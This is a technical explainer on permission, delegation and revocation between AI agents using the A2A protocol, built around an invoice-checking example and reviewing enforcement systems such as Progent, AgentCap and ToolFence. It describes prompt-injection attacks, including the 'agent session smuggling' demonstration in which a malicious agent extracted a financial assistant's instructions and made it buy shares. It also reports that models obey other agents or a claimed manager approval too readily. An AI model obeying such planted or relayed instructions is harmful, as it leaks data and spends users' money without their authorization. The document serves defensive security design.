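Many OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. If the bookkeeping firm's agent passed such a token to an outside text-recognition service, that service could read the company's invoices too.

The "cnf" field prevents this by tying the token to the agent's private key. In DPoP, one common method, the agent signs a short proof for each request. The proof includes the address, the type of request, the time and a code computed from the token. A copied token is useless without the key, and the receiving system rejects reused proofs. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested an implementation on eight cases, including a stolen token, a replayed proof and a proof made for a different address, and it handled all eight correctly.

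The "aud" field limits where the token works by naming its intended recipient. The purchasing agent also needs tokens to log in to its providers. If it used one bearer token at all three approved bookkeeping firms, any of them could present that token to the other two and pose as the manufacturing company. If the agent instead used a separate token for each firm, with that firm named as the recipient, the other two would refuse it.

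Neither field helps when the rightful holder sends a harmful request to the right system. In Hagverdiyev's main experiment, tokens tied to a key stopped no more harmful actions than tokens with the same limits but no key.

### What A2A requires and leaves open

A2A requires the firm's agent to check the caller's permission on every operation, including listing, reading and cancelling tasks, but lets each provider choose its own rules. A2A doesn't require a token like this one, and it doesn't regulate the company's accounting system.

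According to the A2A Project, the provider must check permission before any database lookup that could reveal whether another customer's task exists. Ghumare adds that the agent should give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and a task the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise a caller could guess task identifiers and learn which ones are real.

A provider that pauses a task in the "authorization required" state is only requesting permission. AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification under which agents must not treat the pause by itself as authorization for any operation. The draft does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts, what form it takes or how to revoke it. The agent's developer, the credential issuer or an extension must define these.

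Suppose the finance director approves payment of the 212 invoices. The next day, the firm's agent finds three more and adds them to the same task. Under the draft, the agent can't assume the approval covers them unless the developer, issuer or extension specifies that it does. But A2A has no standard way for the director to limit the approval to "these 212 invoices, today only", so two bookkeeping firms could interpret the same approval differently.

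By default, the firm's agent receives the credential through a separate secure channel and can resume work immediately, without another message from the purchasing agent. Payments could therefore begin before the purchasing agent receives notice that anyone approved them. The A2A Project recommends that the caller, here the purchasing agent, subscribe to updates or keep checking the task.

DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) applies verifiable credentials to these mid-task requests, so that agents could prove qualifications, certifications or regulatory status. That proof might help the finance director decide whether to approve a request, but she would still make the decision.

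### An A2A request doesn't name a skill

The bookkeeping firm reserves "pay-suppliers" for customers on a more expensive contract, so it might write its own rule that the manufacturing company's agent may use "flag-duplicates" but not "pay-suppliers". Under A2A, the firm's software can't apply this rule directly, because the request doesn't identify the skill.

An A2A message has fields for its own identifier, the task, the conversation, the sender's role and the content, among others, but skill identifiers appear only on the Agent Card. A provider that wants to authorize by skill therefore has to infer the skill from text such as "Check these invoices and settle anything overdue," probably with a language model. A mistake by that model could let a customer use a skill it hasn't paid for.

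The scopes listed for each skill have the same problem, because the firm's software must work out which skill a message calls for before it can determine which scopes to require. Attaching permissions to the protocol's own methods is easier. Google Cloud, for example, requires one of two broad scopes to subscribe to a task's updates, and neither identifies a skill.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. For the duplicate check, the purchasing agent would add something like this to its message:

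```json
"metadata": {
  "urn:example:declared-operation:v1": {
    "skillId": "flag-duplicates",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "resources": ["invoices:2026-11"]
  }
}
```

The firm's software can now match "flag-duplicates" against its rules before any work starts. It still has to compare the declared skill with the work requested in the message. If the message also includes a request for payments, the firm's agent should refuse the task or pause it to get authorization.

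The caller writes the declaration, so the declaration can only narrow what the caller may do. If the purchasing agent declares "pay-suppliers" without permission to use that skill, the firm refuses the request.

An honest caller can still benefit from declaring less than it is allowed to do. Suppose the purchasing agent is permitted to request payments but declares only a duplicate check, which is all it needs for this task. If an instruction planted in an invoice later leads it to request a payment during the task, the firm has grounds to refuse.

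In August 2026 this extension was only a sketch, and nobody had registered it. Until something like it exists, a provider could run its payment service as a separate agent with its own address and login. The provider could then tell from the address which service the caller wanted, but it would have two agents to maintain.

### Standing authority and task-bound authority

AGNTCY distinguishes *standing authority*, which an agent has for every job, from *task-bound authority*, which covers one task and ends with it:

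| | Standing authority | Task-bound authority |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The firm's agent may read invoices | The firm's agent may read November's invoices for task 4471 |
| Ends when | An administrator changes the policy | The task closes or the token expires |
| AGNTCY's support in August 2026 | Enforced | Not yet issued |

AGNTCY calls its system *task-based access control*, but the part that works today enforces standing authority. An administrator writes rules about named tools, such as "gmail_find_email", and marks each tool as allowed, denied or needing approval. The system checks the rules on each call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire. The rules work when an agent calls a tool, because the request includes the tool's name, but they can't yet work between two A2A agents.

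If the bookkeeping firm's agent has standing authority to read invoices, it can read them in January, when it has no work to do for the company, and so can anyone who takes over the agent then. Task-bound authority would end when November's task closed, so someone who took over the agent in January would not gain access to the invoices.

AGNTCY argues that attaching authority to an agent instead of a task allowed OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face's systems. This seems only partly right, because those agents began by exploiting an unknown software flaw. A token with narrower permissions would not have fixed the flaw, but it could have limited what the agents were able to do with any credentials they held.

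Tying a token to a task is also difficult in practice, because the accounting system isn't part of the A2A conversation and isn't automatically notified when the task closes. A short expiry is a reasonable substitute. The token in AGNTCY's example expires half an hour after the agent pauses to ask for approval.

The token also can't enforce the purpose of the task. An instruction such as "find out whether we're paying anyone twice" helps the finance director decide what to approve, but the accounting system can't check a request against it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* considers this the unsolved part of the problem. Token formats exist, but a person or program still has to translate such an instruction into permissions that software can enforce.

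### When the details of a payment matter

Permission to read a fixed set of records is fairly easy to specify in advance. Permission to pay is harder to specify, because an agent can use the right tool with the wrong amount or bank account.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to "transfer" from permission to "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope normally grants the broader permission, so a user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 has to let it transfer any amount to anyone. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify the amount and recipient, but each payment then needs its own authorization, and the amount isn't always known when the user makes the request.

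The PAuth system has each service work out what request the user's task should produce. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase uses a language model to translate this into a formula in which the recipient is Citi and the amount is the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and sends anything else, even $101, back to the user for approval.

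In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered requests. The researchers assumed the user's instructions were unambiguous, and the method depends on each service's model translating them correctly. PAuth also requires every service to adopt it and receive the user's task, so a bank might learn more about the user's plans than it does now.

A single company could adopt AgentCap's approach more easily, because the company would need only a gateway in front of its own tools. In AgentCap's sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must first have permission to check the balance. The recipient must also come from a source that the policy marks as trusted. An agent that read "our bank details have changed" in an invoice might try to pay the new account. AgentCap would block the payment if the account number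 appeared only in the invoice and the company had marked invoice text as untrusted.

### How well enforcement works

Most experiments on permission enforcement involve one agent and its tools, not agents from two companies connected over A2A. Researchers plant malicious instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and count how often the agent carries them out. The results still apply to the invoice job, because the accounting system must block requests that exceed the task whether the firm's agent is dishonest or misled.

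Without enforcement, agents can be very easy to mislead. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with carefully written attacks, which succeeded 91% of the time on average when the agents chose each step as they went and 79% when they planned first. Attacks on some models, including GPT-5, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Hagverdiyev measured models' mistakes separately from the harm they caused. He had five small open models work on 128 scenarios with planted instructions, recorded each model's next request, and sent the same request to a test service with different tokens. The models made 2,054 requests outside their task. With a broad token, 1,649 of these did harm, and harmful requests made up between 8.9% and 37.8% of each model's valid decisions. With tokens limited to the task's actions and records, none of them did harm, and the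 service never refused a permitted request.

The researchers supplied the correct limits for every task, which makes this result less impressive. A service that properly enforces correct limits will refuse anything outside them. The experiment shows that enforcement can contain a misled model, but it doesn't show that anyone can set the correct limits for a new task.

Other systems must also produce the limits they enforce. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task, such as allowing messages only to Alice, and ordinary software checks every tool call against them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies in advance from descriptions of the tools and tasks. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a model turns the user's request into permissions before the agent reads any outside text.

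All three teams used AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted attacks:

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Change in tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
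| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | −2.0 points |
| ToolFence | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | −2.3 points |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the teams used different attacks, and even the two GPT-4o agents started from different rates. But all three systems stopped most or all of the attacks with only modest drawbacks.

Enforcement can help an agent under attack finish its original task. The Qwen3-max agent completed 62.1% of its tasks under attack with ToolFence and 55.2% without it. A refusal can return the agent to its original task when it would otherwise have followed the attacker's instructions.

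Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent themselves, against the same attacks as AgentCap. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often allowed only the values its model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate requests. However, AgentCap had an advantage because its own developers wrote its policies while looking at the benchmark's tasks. A company with unpredictable work might not be able to write such well-fitted policies.

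### Which limits matter

Li, Cao and Xiao added limits one at a time and counted how many unauthorized requests still got through in a banking test:

| Limits on the permission | Unauthorized requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% |
| Tool and the source of important values | 85% |
| Those, plus the stage of the work | 45% |
| Those, plus the number of uses | 6% |

ToolFence accepted every legitimate request at all four levels. The researchers added requests that used a permission at the wrong stage or too many times, and the checks for these two violations account for 226 of the 280 refusals across this test and a second one. The sizes of the drops therefore mostly reflect the mix of requests rather than how much the source of a value matters.

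In a separate experiment with planted instructions and false memories, turning off the checks on important values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Checking where a bank account number came from is therefore probably worthwhile for a company that lets an agent make payments.

It also helps to check each value in a request instead of blocking the whole request when part of it came from an untrusted source. An agent summarizing a supplier's email has to include text from the email, but it shouldn't take the summary's recipient from it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) compared this approach with CaMeL, an earlier defence that strictly separates trusted instructions from outside data. On the three strongest models, checking individual values stopped every attack and let agents complete 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL did.

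### How many approvals people have to give

If a person had to approve every call, a single task could require several approvals. Of the 100 legitimate tasks in PAuth's tests, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Many of those calls included intermediate values that the user had never seen and would have had trouble checking.

Progent requires approval only when a change would expand an agent's permissions. As the agent learns more about its task, a model proposes changes to the permission rules. An SMT solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly, determines whether each change would permit anything new. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

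The 1.0% attack success rate in the table comes from a deliberately lax setting that approved every expansion. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, but that result depends on the reviewer paying attention. This process also requires at least one review per task, so the 6% figure understates the work involved.

Progent's failures on a second benchmark, ASB, show why a reviewer might be useful. Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the remaining cases, the attacker's tool seemed relevant to the task and had a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's. The rule-writing model apparently judged these tools by their descriptions, so a publisher could get a tool permitted by wording its description well. Shi, He and colleagues doubt that a person could spot such tools either, unless they knew which tools to trust. Rules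 written by hand with that knowledge reduced attack success to zero.

Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose collecting every scope a job will need and asking the user once. The finance director would have fewer requests to approve, but the agent would hold all the permissions from the start, including any it turned out not to need. This seems acceptable for permission to read invoices and past payments, but not if the same request also includes payment access.

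When a task needs a permission nobody foresaw, ToolFence has a second language model, rather than a person, decide whether to grant it. In one test with Llama 3.3 70B, it consulted this model an average of 0.9 times per task. The extra permissions raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 35.8% to 44.3% and hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. The company would save its employees' time but would again rely on a model's judgment.

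An approval is also only useful if the person sees the important details and the agent can't change them afterwards. AGNTCY's approval notice shows the caller, the agent it is calling and the tool. For a payment, the finance director would also need to see the amount and the bank account. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the exact bytes the computer will run and allows only one use, so an agent can't get approval for one command and then run another. The system reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions, and employees would have to deal with many of those refusals.

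### Attacks that stay within the permission

Permission checks are weakest when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports tests of 609 pairings of a task with an attack, using a simulated model under the attacker's full control. Enforcement failed to stop 18 attacks. In 14 of these, the system couldn't distinguish the attack from the legitimate task because both used the same type of action.

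Attacks that unfold over many steps are also hard to stop. In AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, attackers spread their instructions across several records so that the harmful action looked like a necessary part of the job. ToolFence reduced attack success with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%, a much worse result than on AgentDojo. The model that reviewed new permissions sometimes approved overly broad ones because the attacker had made them appear necessary.

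Checks on the source of a value also fail if the trusted source is wrong. All five unauthorized requests that got past ToolFence's full set of limits came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Similarly, if a fraudster persuaded an employee to change a supplier's bank details in a manufacturing company's accounting system, an agent with permission to pay that supplier would send the money to the fraudster, and every check on its token would pass. To prevent this, an employee should confirm any change by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

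## Passing permission along a chain of agents

Eighteen of November's invoices are in euros, but the manufacturing company pays its suppliers in dollars. The bookkeeping firm's agent needs the exchange rate on particular days to match these invoices with past payments, so it finds and hires a currency agent. The company approved the bookkeeping firm but has never heard of the currency agent.

### What approving the first provider covers

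The company's evidence about the bookkeeping firm doesn't carry over to the currency agent. The key that came with the contract identifies only the firm. The test with 59 duplicates measured the firm's agent together with whatever subcontractors it was using that week, and the firm can replace a subcontractor without changing its own card, key or model. Each extra agent can also introduce errors.

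The company may never learn that the currency agent exists, because A2A doesn't show callers how a provider gets its work done. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a provider may not want to reveal its suppliers to its customers.

The company can still set conditions before it grants anything. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limits that a delegator can attach to a grant, including an expiry time, a maximum chain length and a requirement that several people approve. If the company set the maximum length at one, the firm's agent couldn't pass its access on. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the right to pass on permissions as a separate permission, because an agent that does its job well may still be a poor judge of other agents.

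These limits cover access to the company's systems, but they don't stop the firm's agent from copying an invoice into a message. The contract should therefore say which subcontractors the firm may use and what it may send them.

The currency agent needs no access for this job, because the firm's agent could ask it for the euro's exchange rate on eighteen dates and do the multiplication itself. The currency agent would then learn almost nothing about the company. Passing on permission matters when a subcontractor has to work in the company's systems. To compare the methods, suppose that the currency agent has to read the records itself.

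### Less authority at every step

The rule for a single grant also applies at every step of a chain, so each agent should have less access than the one before it:

| Holder | Access to the accounting system | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Read everything and make payments | When she changes jobs |
| Purchasing agent | Read everything | When the company changes its policy |
| Invoice agent | Read November's invoices and the past year's payments | 17:00 |
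| Currency agent | Read the dates and amounts of 18 euro invoices | 14:30 |

Each grant in a chain can include only permissions contained in the grant before it. Company policy must also allow the currency agent specifically to see these records. The policy for unknown subcontractors might permit access to dates and amounts but never bank details.

### Forwarding the original token

The easiest method is for the firm's agent to send the currency agent a copy of its own token. The currency agent can then read everything the firm's agent can, and the accounting system can't tell the two apart. The same practice can occur one step earlier in the chain, when an agent replays its user's token. *AI Identity* (2026) describes this as a form of impersonation that destroys accountability.

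A copy of November's token wouldn't work without the private key of the firm's agent. To forward a usable token, a developer would have to share the key as well, which would be worse. The firm's agent could instead keep the token and make requests on the currency agent's behalf, but it would have to check every request to avoid becoming a confused deputy.

### Exchanging the token

In OAuth token exchange, an authorization server receives the existing token along with proof of which agent wants to act on it. The server then issues a new token that names the person and the agent in separate fields. After a second exchange, the currency agent's token might include these fields:

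```json
{
  "sub": "finance.director@maker.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "rates.example/currency-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "ledger.example/invoice-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "accounts.maker.example",
  "exp": 1796049000,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["invoices:2026-11/EUR"],
      "fields": ["date", "amount"]
    }
  ]
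}
```

The outer "act" names the current agent, and the inner one names the agent before it. Under the token exchange standard, the accounting system bases its decision on the current agent and treats earlier agents as background information.

This method notifies the company's server about the currency agent before the agent gets access, so the server can refuse. But the server has to identify an agent it has never dealt with. IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), a draft about agents that work in groups, raises the problem that verifying each member and issuing its token separately puts extra load on a server.

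Exchanging a token doesn't automatically reduce access, because the server decides what the new token allows. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, would prevent any step from granting more access than the delegator had and would require systems to validate the whole chain.

Anyone checking the token must also trust the server to list the agents correctly, because the agents don't sign the list. According to *AI Identity*, as of April 2026 no widely deployed token format carried a chain of delegation that others could verify cryptographically.

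### Adding restrictions that nobody can remove

A *macaroon* is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the server that issued it. The 2014 design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The invoice agent's token and the currency agent's version of it could work like this:

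1. The company's server picks a secret key *K* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token identifier).
2. It adds the restriction "read November's invoices and the past year's payments" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, restriction). It gives the firm's agent the text and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The firm's agent adds "only the dates and amounts of euro invoices, until 14:30" and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, new restriction). It gives the currency agent the text and *s*₂.
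4. The accounting system, which has *K*, repeats the calculation. It accepts the request if the final code matches and the request obeys every restriction.

The currency agent can't remove the second restriction because it never received *s*₁, but it can add a third and pass the result to someone else. Biscuits, a newer design, use public-key signatures, so a system can check a token without holding the secret used to create it.

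Tomašev and colleagues propose building "Delegation Capability Tokens" on macaroons or Biscuits. In their example, a token gives read-only access to one project's folder on one Google Drive server, and each agent in the chain can narrow that access further.

However, the firm's agent can create the currency agent's token without telling anyone, so the company has no chance to refuse. A basic macaroon also doesn't identify who added each restriction. The company could require any further holder to prove its identity, but this would bring back much of the work that macaroons avoid.

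### If an attacker takes over the currency agent

Suppose an attacker gains control of the currency agent at 14:10:

| Method | What the attacker can read | Until | Agent in the accounting system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded bearer token | All of November's invoices, including bank details, and a year's payments | 17:00 | Invoice agent |
| Exchanged token | Dates and amounts of 18 invoices | 14:30 | Currency agent, after the invoice agent |
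| Restricted macaroon | Dates and amounts of 18 invoices | 14:30 | Possibly none |

Exchange seems the better choice for this company because it limits the damage and records the right agent. Macaroons suit long chains of small jobs, where contacting a central server each time would be slow. Neither method helps much if the attacker takes over the firm's agent instead, since that agent still has the broader token.

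A2A requires none of these methods. In August 2026, AGNTCY was still designing a token format whose listed features included permissions that narrow at each step. AGNTCY also pointed to an IETF draft on passing a fixed record of the chain between systems, but only within one trust domain.

### Sending a request for permission back up the chain

Suppose the currency agent finds it also needs the dates of last year's payments. Under the A2A Project's specification, it can set its task to "authorization required". The firm's agent, which can't approve this, may then set its own task to the same state. The purchasing agent sees that its task has paused and asks the finance director for approval.

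If she approves, the authorization server should send the credential directly to the currency agent. The specification warns against returning it through A2A messages, because every agent on the way could read it. In this case, copies might remain in the logs or model context of the purchasing agent and the firm's agent. Developers can still agree to send credentials through A2A messages, but the A2A Project recommends that they tie each credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypt any sensitive content so that only that agent can read it.

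Older A2A software may not follow this advice. In Google's 2025 version of the protocol, the client obtained new credentials separately and then supplied them in a later message. Documentation from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, shows an access token inside the body of an A2A message. Only the two agents see the token when they deal with each other directly, but if the receiving agent forwards the message, the token leaks to whoever receives it next.

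AGNTCY argues that the person deciding needs to see both the original objective and the specific action now requested. But the agents' explanation may have passed through two language models by the time it reaches the finance director, and one of them could have shortened "read all payments since last December" to "check some payment dates". The approval page should therefore come from the authorization server and list the exact permission, with the agents' explanation shown separately.

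### Session smuggling

Controls on tokens don't stop one agent from talking another into using its authority. Unit 42 demonstrated this with an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious provider adds its own requests to a conversation before returning the expected answer.

The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. It used A2A to ask a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant sent extra instructions, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't ordered. The user received the news summary both times, and an ordinary chat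 window would have shown nothing else.

The research assistant had no permission to trade, but it acted through the financial assistant, which did, so a check on the token would have passed. This is known as the confused deputy problem.

Unit 42 says this isn't a flaw in A2A itself and that it hasn't seen the attack in real use. Two demonstrations can't show how often the attack would work, and Unit 42's parent company sells products to prevent such attacks. But the attacker needs little beyond a connection to the victim's agent, which an open market for agents provides.

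One defence Unit 42 recommends, asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel, would have stopped the share purchase. It might not have stopped the leak, because answering a question doesn't usually need confirmation. Software could compare each request with the original task and end a conversation that drifts from it, but an attacker can make the questions look relevant.

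The currency agent could use the same trick. It might ask which supplier sent each invoice, supposedly to choose the right exchange rate. The firm's agent has the invoices and can answer, so limiting the currency agent's token to dates and amounts would not stop it from learning the suppliers' names. It would be safer for the firm to handle this conversation with a separate copy of its model that has only the eighteen dates in its context.

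### Do models obey other agents more readily than users?

Some experiments suggest that models are too willing to do what another agent asks. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would run a harmful program on the computer they controlled. The researchers kept the agent's structure the same across different kinds of attack so they could attribute the result to trust between agents. Every model tested ran the program when another agent asked, without any of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

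That 100% is a share of models, so it doesn't measure how often each model would comply. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to comply.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) looked at information instead of commands. In 1,488 chains of interaction, one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive data, and the researchers varied the level of trust between them. More trust led to more risk, but *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) explains that designers can't just lower trust because, in that line of work, higher trust also makes agents more successful at their tasks.

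The closest evidence for models from 2026 concerns permission from a manager. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether models including Qwen 3.5, Grok and Kimi would follow a rule that carried a fine. The researchers varied the rule's wording, the size of the fine and what people in authority said. Compliance collapsed in every model when a manager authorized breaking the rule. For some models, it made no difference whether the rule used "must" or "should".

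This experiment didn't compare agents with users, and there still seems to be no direct comparison on 2026 models. Following a manager's decision may also be correct if the manager is entitled to make it. But the result suggests an easy way to attack a chain, because any agent in it can write "the finance director has approved this". Software should check for a record of the approval before a model acts on such a message.

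Longer chains make careless obedience more dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. If every agent passes along whatever its safety training doesn't forbid, a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the end unchallenged. They want agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous. But an agent that questioned everything would be useless, and they don't test how often agents should question requests.

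### Proposals for accountable delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and states the agent's limits, when the token expires and where to check whether it has been cancelled. Anyone who deals with the agent can then verify whose agent it is and what that person authorized.

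For chains, they add a step that catches misunderstandings before work begins. In their example, a project management agent passes a user's request for financial data to an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies in a fixed format with its interpretation of the permission, which is read-only access to only the amounts and vendor names in one set of transactions. The user or the project management agent approves this interpretation, and the accounting agent later provides a receipt of what it did and which records it used.

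South and colleagues acknowledge that a model may translate a user's words into the wrong permission and that the user may not notice. The scheme also relies on the second organization to enforce limits the first one set. In the invoice example, the company can enforce limits in its own accounting system, but not on the currency agent's computers.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates delegation from ownership. For example, Alice might give her agent permission to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When that permission expires, she still owns the agent, so there is someone to hold responsible if its trades cause trouble a month later.

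Tomašev and colleagues suggest that responsibility should follow the contracts. If the currency agent's mistake makes the company pay a bill twice, the company claims its loss from the bookkeeping firm, which then claims from the currency agent's operator. The firm can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor, which seems fair because the firm chose the currency agent and was the only party able to check its work.

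The company also has to know that somebody checked. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the firm's agent monitor the currency agent and send the company a signed report. The company would then judge how well the firm supervises others, rather than supervising the currency agent directly. Each extra link in the chain adds another report to take on trust, so they suggest that an outside body certify the firm's monitoring.

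In a long chain, responsibility could become too spread out for anyone to accept it. The same proposal therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. The bookkeeping firm might accept liability for a currency conversion but stop before letting a subcontractor make payments. An agent can't pay damages, so its operator would have to agree to this in advance. The proposal includes no experiments, and much of it depends on automated contracts and markets that few companies use.

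The law may hold a company responsible for more than it meant to authorize. South and colleagues explain the doctrine of *apparent authority*, under which an agent's actions can bind a person or company if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. They also describe a case in which Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. How these doctrines apply to autonomous AI agents remains uncertain. Verifiable delegation would at least make it harder for an outsider to claim that an agent seemed to have authority it lacked.

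### Records that show who approved an action

Suppose the company discovers in December that somebody read a supplier's bank details during the job. It would need several records to find out who did it and who allowed it:

| Record | Kept by | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company's authorization server | Who approved which exact permission, and when |
| Token exchange | The company's authorization server | Which agent passed access to which other agent |
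| Access log | The accounting system | Which agent read which records |
| Link between tasks | The bookkeeping firm | Which of its own tasks served task-4471 |
| Signed report | The bookkeeping firm | What the currency agent did and how the firm checked it |

The token's "sub" field names the finance director, but the token alone doesn't prove that she approved anything. She may have approved only the bookkeeping firm's access, while a company rule allowed the exchange automatically. In that case, the approval record should name the rule and the person who wrote it.

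The link between tasks is easy to lose. The company's task with the firm and the firm's task with the currency agent have different identifiers, and only the firm knows that one led to the other. Ghumare notes that developers complain that requests are hard to follow across agents and tools because each layer keeps separate records. He recommends recording the task and context identifiers from the start. The company should require this in its contract, since it can't reconstruct the link afterwards.

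Standards for such records are at an early stage. The IETF draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) combines existing OAuth features, including token exchange, to make chains of delegation auditable without a new protocol.

### Cancelling permission across organizations

Cancelling access to the company's own accounting system is the manageable part, because every request for its records ends there. But cancelling the invoice agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the currency agent's exchanged token. For that to happen, the authorization server has to record which tokens came from which, and the accounting system has to check that record. Restricted macaroons share the original's identifier, so the company can cancel them all at once, but it can't cancel only the currency agent's version unless somebody gave that version its own identifier.

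Short expiry times limit the damage when a cancellation doesn't get through, but a long job then has to keep getting new tokens. If tokens last five minutes, a three-hour job needs 36 of them, and the work stops if the authorization server fails.

Delays can also add up between organizations. Suppose the bookkeeping firm checks the company's list of cancellations every ten minutes, and the currency agent's operator checks the firm's list every ten minutes. A cancellation could take almost 20 minutes to reach the currency agent. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* proposes grants that shrink when trust in an agent falls, with a proven limit on the delay. The limit is useful only if every organization in the chain runs the system.

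Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel tokens along the whole chain when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. This would be faster than waiting for a person to act, but a competitor could also use it to halt the bookkeeping firm's work by making false complaints. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of attack on reputation among the threats.

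Cancelling the task isn't a reliable substitute. Under the A2A Project's specification, a provider tries to cancel a task when asked, but success isn't guaranteed. The purchasing agent can send this request only to the firm's agent, which then has to cancel its own task with the currency agent. The firm's agent may not do so if an attacker has taken it over.

The company also can't cancel a login that the bookkeeping firm issued for its own systems. If the firm saved copies of the invoices in a folder and gave the currency agent access to it, only the firm can revoke that access. The contract can require both firms to delete any data the currency agent has already copied and to confirm the deletion in writing, but the company would have no practical way to check.
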